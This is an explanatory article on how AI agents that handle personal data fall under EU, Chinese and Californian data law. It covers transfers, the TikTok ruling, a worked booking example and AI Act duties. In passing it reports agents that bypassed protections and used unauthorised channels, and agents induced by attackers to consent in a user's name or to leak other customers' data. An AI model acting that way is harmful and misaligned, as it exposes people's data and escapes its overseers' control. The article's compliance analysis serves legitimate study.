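# How AI agents can be held to the data laws of different countries and states

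## What does it mean for an AI agent to obey the data law of a place?

An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that plans a task and carries it out by calling tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies use agents to answer mail, search customer databases and book travel. Much of that work involves information about people, and most countries now have laws on how organisations may collect and use such information and where they may send it. These laws differ a good deal. The European Union has one general statute, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. China has had its Personal Information Protection Law since 2021. The United States has no general federal statute and relies on state laws and federal rules for particular fields.

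An agent can come under several of these laws within a minute. It may read a file in one country, send the text to a language model in another and pass part of it to a booking service in a third, perhaps without anyone at the company having chosen that route. Regulators took up the problem in 2026. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, issued guidance in February, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened a call for evidence on 8 October. The document is not binding, but the answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026).

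### How an agent handles data

The language model at the centre of an agent only takes in and produces text, so a program around it opens files and sends messages. The program sends the model text and reads the reply. If the reply contains a tool call, which is a request to another program, database or online service, the program carries out the call and gives the result to the model. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents, describes this as a loop of reasoning, acting and observing that runs until the task is done. The model runs on a server called the inference endpoint, which often belongs to a different company and may be in a different country from the program.

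A model's context is the text it receives at each step. According to *AgentSys* (2026), a paper on agent security, the context holds the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), descriptions of the available tools, the user's request, and the record of all earlier actions and results. That record grows with every step, so in a plain design the agent sends everything it has read to the inference endpoint at each later step. If an agent calls the model ten times and reads a staff file just before the second call, it sends the file to the endpoint nine times.

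Memory is a separate store that outlasts the task. Developers add it because language models have no memory of their own, as the AEPD points out. It may hold a running profile of each user or notes on how past tasks went. Some developers keep everything in one repository and let the agent select what to use. Others divide the memory by purpose, case and user. The choice matters legally because an agent with a shared repository can use information that someone gave for one purpose in a task with a different purpose.

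Data also moves from tool to tool. *AgentRaft* (2026), a paper on data over-exposure, gives the example of an agent that reads a file, extracts what looks relevant and puts it into an email. The model chooses what to extract, so private details may travel further than the user intended. Larger systems add sub-agents, which take on parts of a task from a coordinating agent. Each has its own context, so every message between them makes another copy of the data it contains.

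The program also keeps a log of its steps, and the model's provider and every service the agent calls may do the same. The AEPD describes logs as a kind of shadow memory. A company needs them to find out what its agent did, but they are also a separate collection of personal data. If the company uses one hosted model for several activities, the model's log combines the prompts from all of them.

With a chatbot, a company could protect privacy at a single point by filtering the answer. Lahjouji and Colaco argue that agents have no such single point, because information can leak in a database query, a tool call, a message to a sub-agent or a memory entry before the agent answers. An agent can therefore break the law several steps before it gives its user a lawful answer.

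### Why nobody knows the route in advance

In ordinary booking software, a programmer specifies that the form goes to a database and then to an airline. A lawyer can map this flow once and check each step, and the map stays accurate until someone changes the code. The developer of an agent supplies a goal and a set of tools, and the model chooses the order of steps as it runs. The AEPD warns that one different token (a word or fragment of a word) or a slow reply from an outside service can change the whole plan, so that the same request takes a different path each time. If a hotel service in Lisbon fails to respond, the agent may try one in Toronto.

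How unpredictable an agent is depends on its design. The AEPD attributes unpredictability to loose control over sources, services and versions, and does not regard it as inherent in agents. A company can fix part of the plan in code or allow only a short list of services. The lawyer can then check a finite set of possible routes, but still can't tell which one the agent will take on a given day.

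Lawyers and engineers disagree about how serious the difficulty is. Minssen, in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, sees a fundamental challenge because systems that create their own workflows upset the assumptions about consent and purpose on which privacy laws rest. Navaie, in *From Rights to Runtime*, an opinion piece for developers, argues that the existing principles are adequate but that the software to enforce them while the agent runs is missing. The AEPD's view is closer to Navaie's. Its guidance compares an agent that arranges an employee's trip with an office assistant or an outside travel agency doing the same job. The data and the services are the same, so the legal analysis has the same starting point.

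That comparison seems right about which duties apply, but it is less useful for showing that the company met them. A human assistant can say which hotels she called and what she told them, whereas for an agent the company has to rely on the logs.

### Whose data it is, and who answers for it

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. Chinese law uses the term "personal information" for much the same thing. A name or passport number qualifies, and so does an entry in an agent's memory such as "the colleague in Madrid who needs a ground-floor room", if someone can work out who that is. The person doesn't have to be the agent's user. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), raised the case of an agent with access to a mailbox. The agent can read messages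 from everyone who wrote to the owner, and those people probably don't know it exists.

The controller is the party that decides why and how personal data is used, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The law firm Bristows explains that any analysis under the GDPR has to begin by identifying the controller. A controller is a natural or legal person, and an AI agent is neither. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, treats an agent as a means of processing, like a filing system, and the company that chose to use it remains responsible.

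The outside services need sorting too. The AEPD does this by looking at what each one receives and what it does with it:

- A service that returns an exchange rate, and cannot link the query to any person, has no role under data protection law.
- A hosted language model that receives personal data in order to work on it for the company is a processor.
- A car-rental firm that holds billing records on the company's employees is a controller in its own right, and an exchange with it runs from one controller to another.

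One run can therefore involve several controllers and processors, and Navaie adds that a party's role may change from one stage to the next. Practice is unsettled. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counts 30 requests in the ICO's call for evidence, one of which concerns what developers should tell the firms that deploy their agents so that everybody's role is clear.

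Regulators have settled that an agent's autonomy does not relieve anyone of their duties under data law. Stan (2026) reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO had learned of agents that bypassed protections and used unauthorised channels, and it put questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. Saying that an agent "obeys" the law of a place is therefore shorthand for saying that its actions keep the people and firms behind it within their duties under that law.

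### Four kinds of legal limit

A localization duty requires an organisation to store or process certain data inside a territory. China's Personal Information Protection Law requires operators of critical information infrastructure, and firms that handle more than a set volume of personal information, to store in mainland China the personal information they collect there. Such a firm would break the rule if its agent kept the only copy of a Chinese customer's record in a memory store in Germany. Data residency refers only to where data is stored, whether or not a law requires it to be there.

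Transfer restrictions limit sending data out of a territory. The GDPR lets a company send personal data out of the EU only on a recognised legal ground, or transfer mechanism, such as standard contract clauses that bind the recipient. This rule applies wherever in the EU the data is stored. If an agent adds new transfers and the company has no ground for them, the AEPD expects the company to redesign the agent or choose another. A separate legal test determines what counts as a transfer, and remote access from abroad can meet it.

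Sector rules apply to one field. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds health care providers, health insurers and the companies that handle patient records for them. It covers a diagnosis in a clinic's records but usually not the same diagnosis in an ordinary employer's travel file. Software that checks only the text cannot tell the two cases apart, because whether HIPAA applies depends on who holds the data and how they got it.

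The limits on purpose and quantity apply even if the data never leaves the company. Under the GDPR, a company may use personal data only for stated purposes that are compatible with the reason it collected the data, and may use no more than it needs. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that has to find out whether an employee is on the guest list of an event. The agent could download the whole list, which would mean processing every guest's data, or it could ask the organiser about that one name. These limits are probably the hardest to automate, because the need for a given detail depends on the task, whereas a server's country is a matter of fact.

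A single act can satisfy one limit and break another. An agent that sends a passport number to a hotel down the street doesn't move data across a border, but it still shares too much if the hotel only needed a surname.

### Instructions, barriers and liability

The easiest way to put the duty into effect is to state it in the model's system prompt, for example as "Do not send health information to hotels". Plain language can also express rules that call for judgement. But the model receives this instruction along with other text, some of it written by strangers in web pages and emails, and nothing outside the model checks that its reply complies.

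A technical barrier works outside the model. The crudest barrier is to give an agent no login for a database, so that it cannot read the data. Navaie proposes a more selective gate that checks every tool call for its purpose, the data fields it contains and the region of the recipient. In the worked example, a call to a hotel service may include the city, the dates and the room type. The gate strips out the passport number and blocks any call that no rule covers. Runtime monitors build on the same idea by checking each of an agent's steps before it takes effect. The ICO envisages such protections in layers, with the supplier's safeguards at the bottom, then the organisation's own limits on which sources an agent may access, and the individual user's choices on top.

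A barrier of this kind works regardless of what the model writes, but it is only as good as its rules and covers only the traffic that passes through it. Navaie's design places the language model inside the gate's boundary. If the company instead rents its model from a provider abroad, the context sent to the inference endpoint, which is the largest data flow, does not pass through the gate and needs a separate check.

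Liability comes afterwards, when a regulator or court orders changes, imposes a fine or awards damages. It can cover cases that no rule-writer foresaw, and it gives companies a reason to pay for barriers. But it cannot bring the data back, and it depends on evidence, which is why Rijo found that the ICO asked about tamper-evident logs, among other things. Sometimes a regulator acts earlier. Several companies had planned to train AI models on private messages obtained through agents and similar tools, but the Irish Data Protection Commission secured commitments that they would not.

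### A booking agent for three offices

In a hypothetical example, a company has employees in Madrid, Shanghai and Los Angeles who book their business travel through an AI agent. The agent's program and memory store run on the company's servers in Frankfurt. Its language model belongs to an American provider and has its inference endpoint in Virginia. Each office keeps its staff files in a local database. For hotels, the agent calls a booking service in Singapore. One Madrid employee's file contains a health note that she has diabetes and needs a refrigerator for her insulin.

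She asks the agent to book rooms for herself and her two colleagues, who are all going to a meeting in Singapore. One run might go like this:

1. The program in Frankfurt combines her request with the system prompt, the tool descriptions and anything in memory about the three travellers. It sends this context to Virginia.
2. The model replies with tool calls for the three staff files. The program queries the databases in Madrid, Shanghai and Los Angeles, and the files arrive in Frankfurt with names, phone numbers, passport numbers and the health note.
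3. The program adds the files to the context and sends everything to Virginia.
4. The model gives the hotel search to a sub-agent, in a message with the names, passport numbers, dates and the words "refrigerator needed for insulin". The sub-agent runs in Frankfurt and uses the same model, so the message goes to Virginia as the start of a new context.
5. The sub-agent sends the city, the dates and the number of rooms to the service in Singapore. The offers come back to Frankfurt, and the program forwards them to Virginia for the model to choose.
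6. The sub-agent books the rooms. This call to Singapore includes the three names, the passport numbers and the words about insulin.
7. The confirmation returns to Frankfurt, and the sub-agent reports to the main agent. Both texts pass through Virginia.
8. The program writes a note to memory in Frankfurt for the next trip, with each traveller's preferred type of room and the Madrid employee's need for a refrigerator.
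9. The agent emails a confirmation to Madrid, Shanghai and Los Angeles. Each email shows all three bookings in full.
10. Logs remain in three places. The company's log in Frankfurt holds every step, the provider's log in Virginia holds the contexts, and the hotel service's log in Singapore holds the search and the booking.

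## When does an agent's action send data abroad, and which laws then apply?

By the end of the booking run, details about three employees are on servers in Germany, the United States and Singapore, and in the inboxes of three offices. The company's legal duties depend on two tests. The first is whether a country's data law covers the company's handling of a record. The second is whether a particular movement of that record counts as sending it abroad. Neither test can replace the other, since the GDPR covers a Madrid firm even if its files never leave the building.

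### Which laws reach the company

Article 3 of the GDPR covers companies in two main ways. If a company has an establishment in the EU, such as a branch or office, the GDPR covers the personal data it handles in the context of that establishment's activities, even on servers elsewhere. If it has none, the GDPR still covers its handling of data about people who are in the EU, whatever their nationality, when the handling relates to offering them goods or services or to monitoring their behaviour there. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities agree on how to read the GDPR, applies this test to each processing operation rather than to a company as a whole, so under its *Guidelines 05/2021* (2023) the same firm can be covered for one task but not for another.

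Article 3 of China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) has a similar structure. The law covers any handling of personal information inside mainland China. It also covers information about people in mainland China that is handled abroad, if the purpose is to provide them with products or services or to analyse or assess their behaviour. Other Chinese laws or regulations can extend it to further cases of handling abroad.

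The California Consumer Privacy Act looks at the size of the business and the residence of the person. It binds for-profit companies that do business in California, decide why and how they use personal information, and meet at least one of these thresholds:

- annual gross revenue above $26.625 million, the figure since January 2025;
- buying, selling or sharing the personal information of 100,000 or more consumers or households a year;
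- earning at least half of annual revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

A "consumer" is any California resident, including an employee. The state's tax rules determine who is a resident. Residents include people who are in California for more than a temporary purpose and people whose permanent home is there but who are temporarily away.

These tests overlap. Suppose the Los Angeles employee spends three months in the Shanghai office. She is still a California resident, so the California act covers her file if the company meets a threshold. The Shanghai office handles her local phone number and address inside China, so the PIPL applies too. When the agent copies the file to Frankfurt, where the company has an establishment, the GDPR covers how it is handled there. All three laws then apply to the same file, and none of them stops applying because another does.

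### What counts as sending data abroad

The GDPR restricts transfers to other countries but doesn't define a transfer, and there is little case law. The EDPB filled the gap with three criteria, all of which an operation has to meet:

1. A controller or processor (the exporter) is subject to the GDPR for the processing in question.
2. The exporter sends the data to another controller or processor (the importer), or makes it available in some other way.
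3. The importer is in a country outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), whether or not the GDPR also applies to the importer.

Courts don't have to follow the EDPB, but the national authorities that impose the fines helped to write the criteria.

The rule covers remote access because of its phrase about making data available. A company makes data available when it opens an account for someone, accepts a request for a remote session or hands over the password to a file. Showing the data on a screen abroad is enough, even if the file stays on a server in the EU. This follows from the rule's purpose, which is to maintain the level of protection once people outside the EU can access the data. Someone who can read a file from another country can usually copy it, and the authorities there may be able to make her do so.

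The second criterion also requires two separate parties. In an EDPB example, an employee of a Polish company opens its databases from his laptop on a business trip abroad. He is part of the company, so there is no importer and no transfer. The company still has to consider the risks of the country he is in, and may have to bar staff from taking their laptops there. Companies in the same corporate group can count as separate parties, and a subsidiary that shares staff data with its foreign parent makes a transfer.

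There may also be no exporter. A woman in Italy who books a room on a New York hotel's own website makes no transfer, because a person is neither controller nor processor of her own data. If she books through a travel agency in the EU, the agency makes a transfer when it passes her details to the hotel. Even without a transfer, she may still be protected, because a foreign firm that targets customers in the EU has to follow the GDPR directly. But the GDPR doesn't apply to a hotel that doesn't target or monitor people in Europe.

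The EDPB doesn't discuss software that books on a person's behalf. An employer's agent seems closer to the travel agency than to the woman at her keyboard, because the employer decides what the software does with staff data. Similarly, when data goes abroad through a website's cookies, the EDPB treats the site's operator as the sender, not the visitor. The case is harder when someone runs an agent for her own holiday. The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal activities, but the firm that hosts the agent may be a controller or processor, and so an exporter.

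The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main data regulator, described three forms of data export in the 2024 edition of its guide to export security assessments. In the first, an organisation sends data abroad that it collected or generated in its operations in mainland China. In the second, the data stays on a server in China, but organisations or individuals abroad can query, retrieve, download or export it. The third is data handling abroad that falls under the PIPL's extraterritorial rule, such as a foreign website's handling of orders from customers in Shanghai.

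EU and Chinese rules agree on remote access but differ on direct collection. When a customer orders directly from a foreign shop, the Chinese regulator counts it as a data export if the customer is in Shanghai, but the EDPB does not count it as a transfer if the customer is in Rome.

### The TikTok decision

In the leading case on remote access, the Irish Data Protection Commission (2025) announced on 2 May 2025 that it had fined TikTok €530 million. TikTok kept data about its European users in the United States and Singapore, and staff in China could open it remotely. *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (Simmons & Simmons, 2025) describes the decision as the first enforcement of the transfer rules to concern remote access rather than storage.

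TikTok relied on standard contract clauses and extra safeguards. The commission found that TikTok had failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" that these gave the data protection essentially equivalent to that in the EU. TikTok maintained that Chinese laws, such as those on counter-espionage and national intelligence, did not apply to data that staff only accessed remotely. But its own assessment described features of Chinese law that ruled out equivalence, and the commission held that TikTok had not properly assessed how far the data was exposed to them. Of the fine, €485 million was for the transfers and €45 million was for a privacy policy that neither named China nor explained that staff there had access. The commission also ordered TikTok to comply within six months or suspend the transfers.

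TikTok appealed, and the Irish courts let the transfers continue in the meantime. Ireland's High Court gave its main judgment on 3 June 2026. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) reports that the court upheld both findings of infringement. The court held that a company must carry out an adequate assessment before transferring data, whereas TikTok had argued that a company need only satisfy itself that protection is adequate. The court also held that a regulator may find a breach because the assessment has a gap, without studying the foreign law itself.

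The court set aside the corrective orders, however, and sent them back to the commission. It found that the commission had wrongly refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law and had given no basis for its view that TikTok's newer privacy measures made no difference. Stanciuc (2026), in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*, reports that at the end of June TikTok could still move European data to China while the commission reconsidered.

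Stanciuc also reported that the fine stood, but that account concerns the ruling of 3 June. The judge dealt with the fines separately on 30 June (Mulcahy (2026), in *TikTok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commissioner*), so the earlier ruling did not settle the amount. Payment is slow in any case, because fines of this kind fall due only once a court confirms them. According to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), the commission has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million.

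A company has to assess the destination country before sending data there, and its privacy notice has to name that country. This is difficult when an agent chooses which services to use. If a hotel service in Lisbon is slow, for example, the agent may switch to one in Toronto when the company has neither assessed Canada nor named it in the notice. An EU decision recognises Canada's data protection as adequate, which may supply the legal ground for the transfer, but the notice would still have to name Canada.

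### The booking run under EU and Chinese law

The analysis depends partly on which legal entities run the three offices. In this example, the company is German, its Madrid office is a branch, and its Shanghai and Los Angeles offices are subsidiaries. The German company decides how the agent works and is the controller for the bookings. After the trip, an engineer employed by the Shanghai subsidiary logs in to the Frankfurt server to find out why the agent was slow.

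The column on Chinese law covers the Shanghai employee's data. "Onward" means the data had left China at an earlier step. California has no column because its privacy act has no rule on sending data abroad.

| Step | Data | Recipient | Country | Transfer under EU law? | Export under Chinese law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query to the Madrid database | Staff file with health note | The same company | Germany | No | No |
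| Query to the Shanghai database | Staff file | German parent | Germany | No, the file enters the EU | Yes |
| Query to the Los Angeles database | Staff file | German parent | Germany | No, the file enters the EU | No |
| Prompt to the model | Request, memory notes, then all three files | Model provider | United States | Yes | Onward |
| Sub-agent's prompt | Names, passport numbers, insulin | Model provider | United States | Yes | Onward |
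| Hotel search | City, dates, number of rooms | Booking service | Singapore | No, it identifies nobody | No |
| Hotel booking | Names, passport numbers, insulin | Booking service | Singapore | Yes | Onward |
| Memory write | Room preferences, refrigerator | The same company | Germany | No | No new export |
| Email to Shanghai | All three bookings | Shanghai subsidiary | China | Yes | No, the data enters China |
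| Email to Los Angeles | All three bookings | Los Angeles subsidiary | United States | Yes | Onward |
| Provider's log | Copies of the prompts | Model provider | United States | Part of the transfer already made | Onward |
| Support access | Company log in Frankfurt | Engineer at the Shanghai subsidiary | China | Yes | No, the data enters China |

The query to Shanghai is an export because a company abroad can retrieve the file, even though the master copy stays in the local database. From the EU's side the data is arriving, but once the German company holds the Shanghai and Los Angeles files, the GDPR covers its use of them. Emailing the Los Angeles employee's own booking back to her office is then a transfer. The EDPB reaches the same result for a service firm in the EU that receives staff data from a company abroad, all of it about people outside the EU, and then returns it.

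The prompts are the largest flow of data abroad. The run sends personal data to Virginia at least six times, and one of these is easy to miss because the hotel search itself identifies nobody. When the offers come back, the program sends them to the model along with the names and passport numbers already in the sub-agent's context. Using a sub-agent makes no legal difference because it is software inside the same company. A message to it in Frankfurt therefore has no importer, and the transfer happens when the program forwards that message to the provider.

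The provider's corporate structure can change where the transfer happens. If the German company contracts with the provider's Irish subsidiary, and the subsidiary passes the prompts to Virginia, the subsidiary is the exporter, though the German company remains responsible as controller. If the subsidiary ran the model in the EU and nobody outside the EU had access, there would be no transfer, even if the parent company were American. But if the subsidiary handed the data to an American authority, that would be a transfer.

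For the Shanghai file, Virginia is the second stop. It isn't entirely clear whether each further stop is a separate export or only something that the terms of the first export must allow. The position is simpler if the Shanghai office runs its own agent and calls the American model directly. In a 2026 client alert, the law firm Reed Smith advises that such a connection may be a cross-border transfer under the PIPL. It also warns of "silent collection" by agents that work from screenshots, which can capture and send whatever is on the screen, including details that never appear in the agent's answer.

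The hotel booking matches the EDPB's travel agency example. A much smaller tool call can also be a transfer. In an opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Navaie describes an agent that is arranging a follow-up with a doctor and uses a translation service outside the European Economic Area to clarify one Italian phrase. Navaie concludes that this was probably a cross-border transfer.

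Saving the note about the refrigerator to memory in Frankfurt is not a transfer, but it leads to later transfers, because the note goes to Virginia whenever the agent uses it for another trip. The support session is a smaller version of the TikTok case. It is a transfer even if the engineer only scrolls through the log, because the Shanghai subsidiary is a separate company in a third country and the log holds every step of the run. If an employee of the German company opened the same log while visiting Shanghai, there would be no transfer.

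### The facts a system needs

To fill in a row of that table, software must identify whose data is moving, which legal entity collected it and where, which legal entity will receive it or be able to open it, and where that recipient is. An agent usually has only a name, a file and a tool description.

A file may show that someone has a Spanish phone number, but phone numbers and passports don't determine whether any of the laws applies. California's test depends on where a person has her permanent home and why she is away from it. The personnel department may know this even if the staff file doesn't record it. It is easier to establish where the data came from, because the program's query identifies the database. But that information tends to get lost when the program pastes three files into one context and the model writes a message that mixes them. Unless the program labels each item with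 its source and keeps the label attached, a later check cannot establish which passport number came from Shanghai.

Facts about the recipient are the hardest to establish. A tool description typically covers what a service does and what input it takes, but it rarely includes the company behind the service, that company's other suppliers or the countries from which its support staff log in. An internet address gives at best a rough idea of where a server is. The recipient can also be a controller in one call and a processor in the next. A language model that has to guess these facts may pick the wrong jurisdiction.

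Companies can also be wrong about where they store data. TikTok told an inquiry by Ireland's Data Protection Commission that it did not store European users' data on servers in China. In February 2025 it discovered that it had stored some there, and it informed the commission in April.

Much of the missing information exists in contracts, personnel records and the register of processing activities that the GDPR requires. The AEPD expects a company that introduces an agent to check whether that register needs new recipients or transfers. Navaie goes further and proposes a live register that software would consult at each call to find the recipient's role, the contract that covers it and the route across borders. But such a register would have no entry for a hotel site that the agent finds in the middle of a task, because someone has to enter each service before the agent calls it.

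## What does European Union law require of agents that handle data?

The booking run sends personal data out of the European Economic Area at least ten times, counting the engineer's login. Under the GDPR, the German company needs a transfer mechanism for each one. It also has to justify what its agent does with the data inside the EU. Newer EU laws on AI, cloud services and health records add duties.

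### Legal grounds for a transfer

The company first looks for an adequacy decision, a finding by the European Commission that a country protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. Companies can then send data there without further safeguards. Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom have such decisions, but Singapore and China do not. The decision for the United States, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, covers only American companies that publicly commit to its principles. More than 3,700 were taking part by November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). The German company can use the Framework for its prompts to Virginia if the model provider has an active certification that covers this kind of data.

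Where there is no adequacy decision, most companies use standard contractual clauses. The Commission issued the current text in 2021, with versions for different pairings of controllers and processors. The importer promises to protect the data, and the people concerned can enforce most of its promises. But a contract does not bind a foreign government. The EU's Court of Justice therefore ruled in 2020, in the case known as *Schrems II*, that the exporter must also examine the law of the destination. This is the transfer assessment that TikTok failed to carry out properly. It has roughly five steps:

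1. The exporter sets out what data it will send, to whom, and where the recipient may pass it on.
2. It examines how the authorities there could obtain the data, in law and in practice, and what remedies people would have.
3. If the protection falls short, it adds safeguards, such as encryption with keys that stay in the EU.
4. If no safeguard closes the gap, it does not send the data.
5. It repeats the assessment when the law or the transfer changes.

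Encryption does little to protect data sent to a hosted language model, because the provider's server has to process the prompt as plain text. In its 2021 recommendations on extra safeguards, the EDPB could think of no effective technical measure for cloud services of this type where the destination country's authorities have excessive powers over the data. The company could replace names with codes before the text leaves Frankfurt and restore them when the reply arrives. This works for choosing a hotel, but the hotel still needs real names for the booking.

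A corporate group can also adopt binding corporate rules, which govern data transfers among its own companies and need a data protection authority's approval. These rules would suit the emails to the Shanghai and Los Angeles subsidiaries and the engineer's login, although the group would still have to assess Chinese law. They would not cover transfers to the model provider or the hotel service, which are outside the group.

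Article 49 of the GDPR allows some transfers by exception, including those to which the person has explicitly consented and those necessary for a contract with her or in her interest. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, by noyb, the campaign group of Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer behind *Schrems II*, gives booking a hotel as an example. The EDPB reads the exceptions narrowly and allows the contract exceptions only for occasional transfers. Under its 2018 guidelines, an employer may send a travelling sales manager's details to foreign clients to arrange meetings, but a corporate group may not rely on the contract exceptions to run its whole staff administration from a third country.

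The Singapore booking probably qualifies, at least for the guests' names. Including the word "insulin" is harder to justify, since "refrigerator needed" would be enough. The prompts sent to Virginia do not qualify, because a model in the EU could choose the hotel just as well.

If an agent finds a new service during a run, an adequacy decision or an exception may already cover the transfer of data to it. Standard clauses cover the transfer only if the company and the service have agreed to them.

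### The EU-US framework in the courts

The Commission adopted the Framework in July 2023. The Court of Justice had annulled its two predecessors, Safe Harbour in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, over American surveillance laws and the lack of legal remedies for Europeans. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the new decision. He argued that the US Data Protection Review Court, which hears complaints about intelligence agencies, was not independent, and objected that the agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court upheld the Framework in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). Latombe appealed, and the Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026.

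On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court gave critics another argument when it upheld the President's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The FTC enforces the promises that companies make under the Framework, and the EU's treaties require independent oversight of data protection. noyb counts 259 places where the European Commission's decision relies on the FTC and concludes that the whole structure has collapsed. In July the EDPB asked the European Commission to review the Framework.

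The officials in charge do not see such a collapse. Duball reports that Alex Greenstein, who directs the Framework at the US Department of Commerce, said the FTC can and must still enforce companies' commitments. A complaint also goes through the company, an independent complaints body and binding arbitration before it reaches the FTC. Schrems was preparing a new challenge but had not filed it.

noyb's conclusion goes further than the present law. An adequacy decision remains valid until the Commission withdraws it or the Court annuls it, so the German company may rely on this one today. But the Court allowed no grace period when it annulled Privacy Shield, and a company would be wise to have standard clauses in place as a fallback. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said that the FTC ruling does not affect those clauses. A judgment against the Review Court could be more serious,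 because a company that uses the clauses also relies on American remedies when it assesses US law.

### Purpose, quantity and memory

The AEPD sees no need for a new legal basis if an agent does only what an office assistant did before, but the company needs a basis for anything the agent does beyond that, such as building a profile of each traveller. To use health data, the company also needs a justification under Article 9 of the GDPR, such as explicit consent or a duty under employment law. The Madrid employee's consent may not be valid, because an employee often can't freely refuse her employer. The company would do better to ask whether the agent needs the diagnosis.

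The AEPD's guide treats an agent's calls to outside tools as partial outputs. These calls go to a service rather than the user, so the user and the company may both miss the personal data in them. The company therefore has to limit the data in each call. The guide recommends restricting which tools the agent can use and how often, filtering the values it sends, and checking what comes back.

In the booking run, the database queries could return names and passport numbers instead of whole staff files. The agent could also email each office only its own traveller's booking, so the Shanghai office would not receive the Madrid employee's details by email.

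An agent can also use less data than a person would. The AEPD suggests using a small language model between steps to remove unnecessary details or raise an alert before data leaves. If the agent visits websites in place of an employee, those sites may learn less about her through cookies.

When an agent keeps data in memory, the question of what the data is for comes up again with each new task. The AEPD describes a customer service agent that keeps old complaints so that it can answer later ones better. The company has to consider whether the agent needs the customers' names to do this. If all cases share one memory, a later user might extract another customer's details with a cleverly worded request. An agent might also reuse a password it was given for one purpose when a different task requires credentials.

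People can ask to see, correct or delete what an agent has stored about them, and the AEPD expects companies to design memory and logs so that they can comply. The right of access may cover even the prompts that employees type. If the Madrid employee validly asks for the refrigerator note to be deleted, the company must search the memory and logs in Frankfurt and make sure the provider deletes its copies in Virginia.

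### Contracts with processors

Article 28 of the GDPR requires a written contract between the company and the provider that hosts the model on its behalf. The provider may use the data only on the company's documented instructions. It must keep the data secure, delete or return it when the service ends, and allow audits. It may bring in another processor only with the company's written authorisation. If that authorisation is general, the provider must tell the company before adding or replacing a processor so that the company can object.

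These terms suit a model that only answers prompts, but they are harder to apply if the company rents the whole agent. The AEPD regards the provider of such an agent as a processor, like a travel agency hired by an employer. Outside services that handle personal data for the provider can then become sub-processors. If the agent sends an employee's email to a translation service it has just found, the provider has probably engaged a sub-processor without giving the company a chance to object.

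A provider that retrains its model on the prompts is using them for its own purpose. The AEPD accepts that this can be lawful, but expects the company to look into it before choosing the provider. It also warns that an agent may accept contract terms or give consent in a user's name by mistake or because an attacker induced it to. The company must document the data flows and the role of each party. Where the effects on people could be serious, the AEPD recommends that the company also test the service and study incidents that other customers have reported.

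### Automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person must be able to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Decisions based on health data face stricter conditions.

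To determine whether an agent's action is a decision of this kind, the AEPD asks whether the result could significantly affect someone's circumstances or choices, have a lasting impact on them, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Sending employees news summaries matched to their stated interests does not meet this test, and choosing between two hotels in Singapore probably doesn't either. But if the agent regularly refused the Madrid employee's trips because rooms with refrigerators exceeded the budget, it could shut her out of important work because of her health, and Article 22 might well apply.

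A decision may still count as automated when a person merely clicks "approve". In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision where lenders relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an agent's ranking of employees could be the decision if a manager always follows it. The AEPD lets companies choose how much autonomy to give an agent, from only making proposals to acting while a person watches. It notes that people tend to accept an agent's decisions without enough scrutiny. Actions that Article 22 does not cover, such as sending an email that discloses personal data, can also do harm, so the AEPD wants companies to plan how to reverse certain actions.

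### AI Act duties and the 2026 postponement

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems largely by risk and has no separate category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) finds that agents meet the Act's general definition of an AI system. The duties that apply to an agent depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes outside the system and whose rights those actions affect. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, but ordinary hotel booking is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If an agent runs on another company's model, the model's provider also has duties.

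Three main parts of the Act apply in December 2026:

- Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025.
- Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, including technical documentation and, for the most capable models, the assessment of systemic risks.
- Transparency duties have applied since August 2026. If an agent writes to a hotel receptionist, for example, its provider has to ensure that she knows she is dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

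The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The postponed duties matter a great deal for agents because they cover risk management, logs, human oversight and cybersecurity. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet these requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. They also want limits on an agent's access rights to be enforced outside the language model. In early 2026 the EU's AI Office had no guidance specifically on agents, and most of the technical standards were still working drafts.

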